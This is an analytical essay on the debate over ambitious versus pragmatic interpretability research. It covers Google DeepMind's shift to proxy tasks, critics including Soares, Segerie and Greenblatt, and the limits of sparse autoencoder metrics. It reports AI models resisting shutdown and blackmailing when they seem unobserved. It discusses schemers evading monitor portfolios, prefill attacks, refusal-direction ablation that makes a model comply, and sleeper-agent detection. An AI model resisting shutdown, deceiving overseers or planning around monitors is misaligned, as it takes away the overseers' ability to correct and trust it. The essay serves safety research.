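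The commenter thinks ambitious work could ultimately achieve much more. Developers who understood what had gone wrong could correct the cause instead of suppressing the symptom. A signal based on deeper understanding might also be harder to get around, even if developers trained against it just as hard. This second claim is plausible but speculative, since training against any explanation creates pressure to get around it, and a more complete explanation would at best leave fewer ways to do so.

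This argument depends on the ambitious programme succeeding in time. The commenter finds that plausible because some research agendas look reasonably promising, AGI may be more than a few years away, and AI could do much of the work. "Promising" here means that an agenda could produce results given ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. Google DeepMind's team thinks AGI may arrive in well under ten years, so the two sides can agree on how promising an agenda is and still disagree about whether to fund it.

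Handing interpretability work to AI would help with the timing, but Olah points out that people would then rely on AI to audit AI and would have to ask whether they could trust the auditor. He suspects that many ways around this problem would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety measures, which defeats much of the purpose of having several. He still thought in 2023 that handing the work to AI might prove necessary.

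### Glass lenses and the moons of Jupiter

David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, defends open-ended research on different grounds. When asked at a workshop for his opinion of Nanda's post, he replied with a story about Venetian glass (*In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau, 2025). Around 1600, artisans on Murano were grinding very clear glass into spectacle lenses, which Bau calls "Pragmatic Glassmaking". In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next year, built his own with lenses of Murano glass, and improved the magnification from threefold to twentyfold. He showed the Venetian Senate that it made distant ships visible hours before anyone could see them unaided, and the senators doubled his salary.

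Galileo then turned the telescope from ships to the sky and saw moons orbiting Jupiter, which changed people's picture of the universe. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because humans used to be the only example of rational thought, and researchers now have a second one that they can take apart.

Galileo's story supports the case for full understanding, but a pragmatic researcher could also use it to argue for building tools for practical problems first and exploring with them out of curiosity afterwards. Galileo had a telescope because artisans had spent years making lenses for people who couldn't read without them, and his improvements impressed senators interested in military uses. Google DeepMind's approach leaves room for curiosity, although a two-week limit on exploration suits initial observations better than the long work of understanding them.

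A reader also objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, since he had long been wrestling with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would bear on them. Bau agreed and edited the essay to say more about Galileo's interest in whether the Earth goes round the Sun. In the revised version, Galileo had a question and pointed his telescope where he might find an answer. This is quite different from following curiosity wherever it leads, and a bit closer to what the pragmatists recommend.

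Bau isn't mainly arguing about safety. He divides interpretability into three goals: catching models whose outputs differ from their internal knowledge, helping people understand more of the world, which he ranks as most important, and answering scientific questions about thought. His argument for the third would hold even if that work never helped anyone catch a scheming model, so it is a poor answer to someone who worries mainly about scheming. Olah connects curiosity to safety more directly. Because the field is so young, he expects researchers who follow their own taste to be more productive in finding the insights it needs than researchers who work backwards from safety goals.

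### Whether the detail is too much

The commenter who doubted that any person could hold all the detail of a large model also came to doubt the fallback of settling for good informal arguments about what the model does, citing two problems. The first is self-repair. Researchers usually test whether a component matters by removing it and seeing how much worse the model gets, but networks often compensate for the loss. If a component adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and later components add 2.5 when it is missing, the test shows an effect of only 0.5. The second is that some components, called negative heads, lower the right answer's score, so removing one can make the model look better.

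Nanda made a similar objection after Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that neurons are much easier to read than almost everyone had thought. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Nanda replied that a neuron for pointed objects could still be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is far-fetched, but 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a plan could involve more than two neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* notes that Cammarata has not yet released his technical paper.

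Defenders of the ambitious goal reply that networks should be unusually easy to study. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that researchers have complete access to a model's weights and activations and can run as many experiments as they can afford, which no biologist can do with a living thing. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this being true. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* similarly argues that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists, since people designed and built these systems. But people designed only the training process, not the algorithms it produced.

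Access to a network's internals may not be the main obstacle. Bau told Mounk, in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, that computer scientists can look at billions of neural signals within minutes, while neuroscientists may spend five years on a handful of neurons. The hard part is making sense of the signals, which requires that a network contain an explanation much shorter than itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue for the hypothesis that networks do contain explanations people can extract and understand. Gao admits that full understanding might not be possible, but defends the attempt as a big gamble that would be very valuable if it succeeded.

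Some of the case for pursuing full understanding holds even if the bet fails. Supporting Olah's "never" would require a nearly complete account, because the part left out could contain the lie. The debugger argument requires much less, since programmers often find faults in programs they don't fully understand. That aim may be too modest to call "ambitious", but Gao's critic still wanted most of the ambitious research to continue, partly because much of it seemed more likely to carry over to very different future AI systems, which is most of Gao's second argument.

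## The case for working on measurable problems

Neel Nanda used to believe that looking inside a model was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. A deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but its internal computation would presumably be much harder to fake. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), which he published seven months before his team announced its change of direction, Nanda explained why he had changed his mind. He still thought that behavioural tests had deep flaws, but interpretability had flaws that looked just as hard to fix.

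### No single reliable method

Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth for measuring how much. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that deception would be part of the cleaner structure, but he can't be sure. A smart enough model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. He is therefore more hopeful about showing that a model is misaligned than about showing that it isn't.

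One reader of the essay suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get around this by running only that part, leaving out the rest and any deception in it. Another replied that existing explanations cover something like 20–50% of the behaviour of even the tiny parts of models they are about. A third was mainly concerned that nobody knows how to get to 99.9%.

Nanda wants to combine many imperfect safeguards. A weak safeguard is worth adding if it fails in different cases from the others. Probes that need little compute could monitor everything a model does and trigger a more compute-intensive check when something looks wrong. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring.

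The benefit can be large. Say that five safeguards each miss a quarter of a model's attempts at sabotage, and that their misses are independent. An attempt then gets past all five with probability

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001

which is about the level that Nanda has in mind when he talks about high reliability. But a model that knows about the safeguards may be able to plan around all of them. If there is a 10% chance that the model can do this, the probability becomes

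0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101

and adding five more safeguards of the same kind would barely help. So a portfolio could work very well against clumsy schemers and do little about the most competent ones.

Nanda more or less accepts this. He doubts that any method will provide reliable safeguards against superintelligence, and thinks interpretability would be worth funding even if it only helped with earlier systems, which could be dangerous but should be easier to control. He isn't very confident in his forecast, partly because he can't predict what a large number of AI researchers working on interpretability might discover. One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* agreed with most of the argument but thought Nanda relied too much on reading the chain of thought, since the models that most need watching may not reason in words.

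### Goals that partial understanding can serve

Researchers who can't get high confidence can look for problems that don't require it. Google DeepMind selects its theories of change this way in the companion post to its announcement, arguing that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but not at being complete or precise. One is to investigate a model after it has done something harmful and determine whether it was scheming or confused. The team calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Investigators need enough evidence about one incident, not proof that the model would never scheme.

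That is a much more achievable goal, but it starts from a model that has already been caught misbehaving. In a footnote, the team concedes that this is an easier problem, and that solving it would not show how to handle a model that seems aligned but may be deceiving people.

It applies to only one of the team's theories of change, though. Another is to get useful work out of a possibly misaligned model through AI control, which doesn't require anyone to catch the model scheming first. Here Google DeepMind expects interpretability to contribute mainly monitors that take little compute and investigations of suspicious behaviour. Researchers can usually test control measures by asking a capable model to defeat them. The team notes that this works less well once the measures include an interpretability tool, because the tool depends on facts about the model's internals that the test doesn't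 capture. So interpretability's contribution is hard to measure in the part of the programme that deals most directly with a scheming model no one has caught.

### From the danger to a task

Google DeepMind illustrates how to choose a project with the theory of change that people would like to catch an AI that is scheming against them. This goal includes many smaller problems, and the team turns two of them into North Stars, each with a task researchers could attempt today.

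| | Hidden goals | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| North Star | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Detect deception in future systems |
| Proxy task | Give a model a known goal, then have researchers or AI agents who don't know the goal try to extract it | Detect lies that models tell in natural settings, for instance when someone asks whether they faked tests |

The researchers then try the simplest methods that might solve the proxy task. They keep asking how someone could succeed at the task without getting closer to the North Star, and they change the task if it stops being informative.

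The team has doubts about both tasks. In one well-known exercise on hidden goals, researchers could search a set of training documents that included some obviously suspicious ones, so a good search tool could account for much of their success. The second task, lie detection, first requires natural examples and decent reasons for calling them deception. The team says it would be reasonable to leave this task alone until better examples turn up. Scheming is clearly on the team's agenda, but a good score on either task would so far be modest evidence about a competent schemer.

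A project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, shows the method working on a related problem. Training data sometimes contain a misleading cue that developers can't realistically remove. For example, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. The North Star was to control what a model learns despite such cues. For the proxy task, Casademunt and Juang used data in which every example contained such a cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data.

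The researchers could not use the usual remedy of collecting better examples. After several ideas failed, they found that they could remove the directions representing unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. The method could also prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Google DeepMind warns that enough training pressure will break any intervention of this type. It expects these interventions to work best when they nudge a model toward one of two solutions, either of which it could easily have learned.

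A proxy task can also be a prediction. For example, if a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in its activations, then removing that direction should make the model comply. The prediction doesn't have to be about safety, as long as understanding the behaviour would help with the North Star. This is the team's answer to people who fear that measurable tasks must be narrow benchmarks.

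### The simplest method that works

Method minimalism is the rule that researchers should try simple methods before complicated ones. Google DeepMind suggests starting with prompts, steering vectors, probes and the chain of thought. Another simple method is the prefill attack, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The rule applies even when researchers chose a problem because they thought only interpretability could solve it, since they might be wrong.

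Some of the reasons for starting with simple methods are practical. Each extra layer of complexity adds another setting to tune and more places for bugs, and people running a large model won't use a tool that is too complicated. A method's simplicity also depends on what a laboratory has already built. If simple methods fail, the team wants researchers to find out why and then develop better ones. It would also welcome a very complex method from the ambitious programme if that method verifiably worked on an important task.

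The DeepMind team also no longer thinks that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous. To investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down, the team only needed to read the model's chain of thought and make the prompt clearer. But in follow-up work, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team couldn't look inside those models, but speculates that their training on code makes them seek out anything that looks like a coding puzzle. The team's explanation for Gemini may well be right, but it evidently doesn't cover every model that resists shutdown.

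A commenter on the announcement saw a similar problem with prefill attacks. They may work now because current models don't watch for them, in which case comparing methods on current models would favour a method that is about to stop working. The commenter proposed teaching a model about prefill attacks and then repeating the comparison. The team replied that a model organism is fine for testing one specific thing that researchers expect in future models, but poorly suited to open-ended exploration in the hope of discoveries that generalise. The two largely agreed. For a pragmatic researcher, then, the simplest method that works on today's model is only a provisional answer, and the proxy task sometimes has to include an opponent who knows the method.

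### Curiosity with a deadline

When a project starts without a task, Google DeepMind asks researchers to begin in a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, such as reasoning models or real misbehaviour in deployed models. This rules out very small models and most model organisms, because it is too easy to spend months studying quirks that exist nowhere else.

Researchers can then follow their curiosity for a period they fix in advance, ideally about two weeks. Every few days they should check whether they have found anything, and when time runs out they should preferably talk to someone outside the project. They may extend the deadline once. At the end they need some objective evidence that doesn't rest entirely on interpretability's own concepts. Finding an SAE feature that looks like awareness of being tested is weaker evidence than showing that a vector made from test-related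 prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, also supervised by the team, worked in roughly this way. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from and found that the two mostly predicted the same words. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. When the researchers wrote "Wait" for the base model, it could go back over its work fairly well too, so perhaps the extra training had mainly taught the model when to do this. To test this idea, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer it into backtracking, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They could hardly have chosen that test at the outset, because the idea came from comparing the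 models.

Two weeks may sound hopelessly short for a breakthrough, but a deadline also lets researchers try many more ideas. Say that one idea in 100 leads to a breakthrough and that each takes 26 weeks to play out. Without a deadline, a breakthrough costs 100 × 26 = 2,600 weeks of work on average. Now suppose that a check at two weeks stops every bad idea, and mistakenly stops 60% of the good ones as well. Researchers have to start 250 ideas to get one breakthrough, which costs

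250 × 2 + 24 = 524 weeks

The deadline would do more harm than good only if it stopped more than about 92% of the good ideas. These invented numbers favor the deadline, since real checks let some bad ideas through and researchers have a limited supply of equally good ideas. The deadline works worst on problems where even the right idea shows no results for months, and the hardest safety problems could easily be like that. Google DeepMind allows more time where results take longer, as in designing new kinds of network, and lets researchers keep working on the same problem with a different approach every two weeks.

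### A team that works differently

Jack Lindsey leads a five-person team at Anthropic that Google DeepMind admires and that is much more relaxed about the need for objective tasks. Its members take an interesting question and try things until they understand what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

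His team began steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 after someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Searching for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour would have been a mistake, because that vector might have caused misbehaviour directly. Aiming only to suppress the model's talk of tests wasn't enough either, since several vectors did that without leading to blackmail. The researchers had to explore further to understand the difference.

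Another project under Lindsey, led by Christina Lu, started from the question of what "the Assistant" is, meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a definite goal before they found a direction that seemed to represent this character. They arrived at measurable questions only afterward, such as whether holding the model at a high value along that direction makes it harder to manipulate without making it less capable. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the project might have gone nowhere if it had begun with proxy tasks.

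The DeepMind team explains the difference by saying that Lindsey's team has excellent research taste and early access to new models and their training records, so it has plenty to discover. The DeepMind team doesn't expect most researchers to have these advantages. But it has similar access itself, and it found its own work much less productive before it had a North Star in mind. When it read records from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, it found some awareness of being tested and some odd displays of frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". Two successful teams disagree about how much a proxy task should guide research, so the case for using one as a check at the end is stronger than the case for using one from the start.

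### What the team claims, and what it grants

The team's answer to the charge of neglect depends on three claims about how research goes, any of which could be false.

One argument for working on measurable problems is that useful tools accumulate. Google DeepMind thinks that most facts about today's models won't matter directly for safety, and that the lasting contribution is usually knowledge of which methods work. By this standard, the discovery of features that track whether a model knows about something mattered more as evidence that SAEs can find things nobody was looking for than for what it revealed about hallucination. The argument fails if methods have to be reinvented for every new generation of models.

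The team also holds that applying methods leads to understanding. Its main evidence is its own work on SAEs, where it learned far more by trying to use them than by improving their accuracy. That work produced understanding of a tool, but the critics mostly care about general understanding of models, which applied work may or may not produce.

The last claim is that ambitious work has shown too little progress to justify its share of the effort. Google DeepMind also gives a reason to think the task is getting harder. A model with about 50 layers can perform roughly 100 sequential steps of computation to produce one token (a word or word fragment), but around 100,000 over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. Most existing tools examine one token at a time. The team wants to judge ambitious research by its results on tasks, as it judges its own. People who expect full understanding to become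 useful only when it is nearly complete would reject that test. The team also finds it hard to tell how many people are really attempting full reverse-engineering, so its view of their share of the effort is partly an impression.

The team arguing for work on measurable problems concedes that basic science may have heavier tails, meaning that a few unpredictable discoveries account for most of its value. Its members disagree about how much priority to give basic science, but they agree that some researchers should ideally follow their curiosity. The team can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with time and investment, and it wants reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several. Its recommendation concerns the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on, so it is fairly modest and becomes weaker as more people follow it.

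The case for working on measurable problems depends on researchers being able to learn from their mistakes in time. Rohin Shah thinks people can already make progress by trial and error on interpretability and on overseeing superhuman systems, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview he recorded with Shah three days after the announcement. Shah expects to see problems coming, though he accepts some risk that methods will stop working when AI becomes powerful enough to take over. Wiblin objected that success in aligning current models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones. If Shah is right, measurable tasks are a good way to approach even the hardest problems, but good results on earlier tasks may offer little protection if the first serious failure is one that nobody can detect or recover from.

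Shah's wider safety group at Google DeepMind has since moved further towards practical work. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the group as "fully in the midgame" and more focused on getting its work into production. They also believe the group has helped move the field away from the view that a model's chain of thought is often unfaithful, though this is the group's assessment of its own influence. Neither statement evaluates the interpretability team's new approach. In December 2025 that team had described work on making current models safer as a "diversifying bet", worth making partly because it would probably have done some good even if the team's other ideas about AGI proved wrong.

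## The case that neither kind reaches the hardest problems

Before Google DeepMind changed direction, several critics had argued that interpretability was unlikely to solve the hardest problems however researchers went about it, but they disagreed about what to do instead. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when he wrote *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* in 2022, wanted far more ambitious work. Others wanted researchers to leave interpretability for other safety work, or to study models at a coarser level.

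### When abilities outrun alignment

Soares asks whether each of about a dozen plans for aligning AGI would survive what he calls the sharp left turn. This happens when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains, but whatever kept it well behaved during training doesn't carry over to them. He models this on human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and the desires that evolved as a result served that end fairly well until people became clever enough to invent birth control.

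Soares expects much of the AI's new ability to come from outside the training process, just as much of human knowledge accumulated in culture and textbooks instead of genes. Developers might not notice a problem at that point, and if they did, they might be unable to train it away. He imagines someone scanning mammal brains throughout evolution and learning to tell what the animals see. The scans work well as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and a tool for reading the visual cortex reveals very little about what someone is thinking when they work through a proof in topology.

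Soares thinks interpretability would solve the hard problem only if three conditions held, and he is sceptical of each: the tools kept working on fairly difficult concepts after the jump, the AI's design happened to let people aim it at a goal of their choosing, and the tools gave people a deep enough understanding of this alien mind to do the aiming. Someone who gave each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all three a 0.5³ ≈ 13% chance.

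He still endorses interpretability, and does not include it in his complaint that most alignment research has little to do with the hard parts. He expects it to make some other plan work better, once someone has such a plan. He would count it as a serious attempt to solve the problem if researchers aimed to understand minds well enough to rebuild them in the short time available after the first AGI. In 2022 he thought their goals were much more modest. By this standard, pragmatic work is useful but is not an attempt to solve the problem, and even a complete account of a present-day model would be only a start.

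Soares had criticised Owen Cotton-Barratt's proposal for truthful AI. Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments, where he agreed that he wasn't working on the hard part but denied that he was missing the point. He couldn't yet see the hard part clearly, and thought that tackling it directly too early would probably produce work he would later consider irrelevant. He preferred to work on things with some bearing on alignment and to check periodically whether the central problem had become clearer. A pragmatic researcher could give the same defence, provided that they also make those checks.

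Another commenter asked why understanding chimpanzee brains wouldn't help with human ones. Someone reconstructing Soares's view answered that a perfect understanding of how GPT-3 reasons would be worth having, but that nobody was close to it, and that there would be far less time to solve the equivalent problem for a much more capable AI. On this reading, the disagreement with pragmatic researchers is partly about how abruptly AI will improve, because gradual improvement would let them repair their tools as they go.

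### Looking for a plan that does not exist yet

Nanda once listed 20 ways interpretability might reduce risks from AI. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through the list and rejected most of it. He was particularly doubtful about auditing models for deception, which he took to be the main reason people worked on interpretability.

One of his arguments comes from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power need not have a plan for seizing it, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model may behave well because it reasons that obeying an overseer is generally a good way to gain influence. Auditors could then search its activations for a plot and find nothing, even though the model would turn on its developers if it got the chance.

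This is a serious problem for probes and SAEs, because they detect only what a model computes on the text auditors give it. Auditors could write prompts that seem to offer the model an opportunity, but a capable model may recognise them as tests. The argument is weaker against the ambitious programme, which aims to work out from the network itself what the model would do in situations nobody has tried. But the argument still means that the programme would have to explain dispositions as well as thoughts.

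Segerie also criticises Olah's idea of listing all of a model's features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that only recognises dangerous objects. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and a list of features doesn't distinguish them. A system can also be deceptive without having any single dangerous part, just as a molecule's danger is hard to predict from its atoms.

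Olah wanted to study circuits as well as features, and a circuit can show what the model uses a feature for. Segerie dismisses this as the same plan restated, which seems too quick. His better example is an AI that follows the rule "consult a recipe book and take the actions written in it". Researchers could understand that rule perfectly and still not know what the AI will do, because its actions depend on what the book says. An agent that reads instructions from the internet or writes notes to itself poses much the same problem.

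Finally, he thought that people could usually do better without interpretability. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he would expect the discovery to have come mostly from ordinary prompting. He wanted developers to keep models reasoning in readable English so that people could monitor the text. Even a complete solution to interpretability would leave many dangers in place, just as people understand nuclear weapons very well and still have to worry about them. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* therefore recommends supporting regulation, testing for dangerous capabilities, demonstrating risks publicly, and slowing AI development until people are ready to align it.

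Rohin Shah gave the most specific reply in the thread. He saw interpretability as a source of new abilities that other safety methods could use. If a tool could verify which topics a model was thinking about, AI debaters could criticise each other's hidden reasoning as well as their stated arguments. A tool that identified the deciding consideration behind a model's decision would make it easier to construct situations that expose bad decisions. After an alarming incident, investigators could use such tools to find out whether the model had been deceiving people or had lacked a fact. Google DeepMind's team adopted much the same aim two years later.

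Shah also pointed out that two of Segerie's objections would count against almost any technique for building aligned models, not just interpretability: that others could use it to build more powerful AI, and that training against a tool teaches a model to fool it. This is a good reply to those two objections, but it doesn't answer the argument about plans that do not exist yet.

Richard Ngo objected to asking how research will pay off, as he later did in response to Google DeepMind's announcement. Segerie answered that this reasoning would excuse any research, and that specific arguments are the only way to tell which directions are promising. Ngo suggested looking for deep problems that display fascinating phenomena and allow rapid feedback, but he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably going into interpretability. The researcher Abram Demski thought much of the post showed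 only that existing work was unimpressive, and that people could respond by doing better work. He was considering a project of his own on finding a model's goal and replacing it, an approach the post had barely criticised.

### How much understanding would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, took a narrower position in the comments on Segerie's post. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability, by which he meant explaining small components and building upward from them, "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful", and that it was very far from doing so. He thought top-down methods, whether or not they looked inside the model, had a clearer way to be useful without such complete success.

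His definition of success is unusually exact. Researchers would split a model into parts, choose one at random, and almost always be able to explain 90% of the work that training did on it. Roughly speaking, if they could explain a whole model this well, they could build one that performed as if it had received 90% of the original's training compute.

This is much harder than explaining 90% of a model's performance, because late training improves a model only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's prediction error is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the compute used to train it. Cutting *C* by 10% then raises the error by only about 0.5%. If researchers rebuilt a model from their explanations and its error was 10% higher than the original's, the rebuilt model would be equivalent to one trained with this fraction of the compute:

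1.1^(−20) ≈ 0.15

An explanation can look nearly complete while missing most of what training achieved. Greenblatt complained in 2023 that published explanations typically did worse than much smaller models, even though researchers had picked the parts they could explain best.

He also estimated how long a successful explanation would be. If human concepts can shorten the description of a model with a trillion parameters by at most a factor of 1,000, then, counting one bit for each parameter and ten for each word,

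10¹² ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 = 10⁸ words

or about 200,000 pages. People would have to consult it through some kind of query system.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the search for a mechanistic explanation of AI models was a mistake from the start. They regard neural networks as complex systems, like the weather, whose large-scale behaviour comes from countless weak interactions, and meteorologists don't forecast by tracing molecules. They also doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of model weights to an explanation that a person could keep in mind, which would have to be less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.

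That would be a billionfold reduction, whereas Greenblatt's version of success requires only a thousandfold one. So the argument rules out a short explanation but not a long one that people can search. Scheming would still be hard to detect with a searchable explanation, because the evidence could be spread over many pages that each look harmless.

Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger argument, which is that summaries leave out unusual cases, where a system's risks often arise. A scheming model waiting for a rare opportunity is one such case. But the argument also counts against the coarser methods they prefer, which summarise a model even more heavily.

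Much of their case rests on the field's past failures. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months locating the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found that these components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Some of the other failures are less relevant. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an input that influenced a decision and do not trace circuits.

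The two writers would scale down mechanistic research and plan on the assumption that it will fail. They would back representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, much as a steering vector does. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, and they credit it with making models more honest and harder to attack, and with removing dangerous knowledge from them. They even use Amodei's comparison of interpretability to an MRI scan to support their case, since an MRI shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

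### What later results changed

Segerie reassessed his own post around the start of 2025. He had become more optimistic, mainly because SAEs worked better than he had expected. He was also surprised by how well simple probes detected "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, but he wanted to know whether this would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He now thought it was a little too strong to call auditing deception with interpretability "out of reach", and preferred to say that auditing without interpretability was much simpler. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. A possible exception was a company's claim that SAEs had let it control a model's output more precisely than prompts or fine-tuning.

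Events later in 2025 supported both halves of that revised judgement. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing its training and instructions. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who otherwise defends the field, concedes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he has no comparable success story for interpretability in safety. If he had to judge a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing for now, but would also invest in interpretability because he expects such testing to fail eventually.

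In the opposite case a few months later, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. Segerie's prediction that prompting would mostly suffice was wrong in this case. However, steering is the kind of coarse method that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend and Greenblatt had exempted from his criticism, so its success did little to show that detailed circuits are useful for safety.

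Hendrycks and Hiscott seem to have anticipated the field's priorities better than they described its results. Seven months after their article, Google DeepMind announced its own move away from complete reverse-engineering. Their claim that returns had been "roughly nonexistent" is harder to defend. Potts points out that researchers designed better networks using the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue repeated patterns. This is a benefit to AI capabilities. Segerie had originally feared such benefits, but by 2025 he considered them small.

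Greenblatt remained sceptical after the early work on SAEs. *How Useful Is Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) opens with the view that the results were encouraging but that the field still failed to explain much of what models do. Later circuit work has explained more, though nobody has come close to explaining randomly chosen parts of a large model to his standard. His position has also become easier to accept as coarse methods have succeeded, because it allows that interpretability could help without meeting that standard.

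Later results have hardly tested Soares's argument. He said in 2022 that his view did not predict much further evidence before the sharp left turn, so the good behavior of models since then is only weak evidence for or against it. If interpretability tools kept working through several generations of models, that would be reassuring about gradual progress but would not show that the tools could still work after a sudden jump. If the tools repeatedly failed even between ordinary generations, his pessimism about interpretability would be much more plausible.

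## Whether either approach can tell that it is making progress

Nobody can test an argument about a sudden jump in AI abilities until the jump happens, but each side also accuses the other of a fault that people can check today. Google DeepMind's team thinks that ambitious researchers can work for years without knowing whether they are making progress. Critics answer that pragmatic researchers measure the wrong thing. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, had already reported that most studies use improvised evaluations, which makes progress hard to measure. The best-documented case is SAEs, which the DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving by one measure before trying another.

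### What a good SAE score meant

Nanda (2024), in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, listed the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. With *a* for a model's activations and *f* for the strengths of the features, the standard way to train an SAE is to minimise

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|)

where *â* is the SAE's reconstruction of *a*. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE should give up to keep that total low. Neither term depends on whether a person can make sense of the features. Researchers hoped that sparsity would take care of that.

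To see how much the error matters, researchers put *â* back into the model in place of *a* and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the next word. They usually report "loss recovered", which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines so that a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0%. Suppose a model's loss (its prediction error) is normally 3.0, rises to 10 when researchers replace the activations with zeros, and is 3.35 with the SAE's reconstruction. Then

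loss recovered = (10 − 3.35) / (10 − 3.0) = 0.95

This score overstates how close the SAE is to finished, because replacing activations with zeros does so much damage that almost anything looks good by comparison. Against a gentler replacement that raised the loss only to 5, the same SAE would score (5 − 3.35)/(5 − 3.0) ≈ 0.83. The remaining loss gap of 0.35 may also be large. If loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is training compute, developers would get a loss of 3.35 with only (3.35/3.0)^(−20) ≈ 11% of the original compute.

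A real SAE showed a similar contrast. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) described an SAE with 16 million features that they had trained on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This result is old and is weak evidence about the best SAEs of 2026, but researchers still use loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relies on it throughout to check that the model still works.

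Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the features were the right ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a proof for a simple case in which all the activations lie along a single direction *v*. An SAE can build *v* from two features that lean away from it by the same angle θ on opposite sides, so that the sideways parts cancel:

*v* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / (2 cos θ)

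A second SAE can do the same with features that lean in a different sideways direction, and both reconstruct every activation perfectly. The overlap between a feature from the first SAE and one from the second is cos²θ, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When θ is 80 degrees, the overlap is about 0.03, so two laboratories could report almost unrelated features and the same perfect score. This is a special case, because real activations vary in many directions at once, but it shows that accurate reconstruction does not prove that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

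SAE researchers knew that their scores were incomplete. The gated-SAE paper also reports a manual inspection of features, and *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, calls the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy "necessary but not sufficient". It adds that this trade-off had dominated recent SAE development, while results on interpretability were often secondary or inconclusive. Google DeepMind says it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation readable.

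### A task with a right answer

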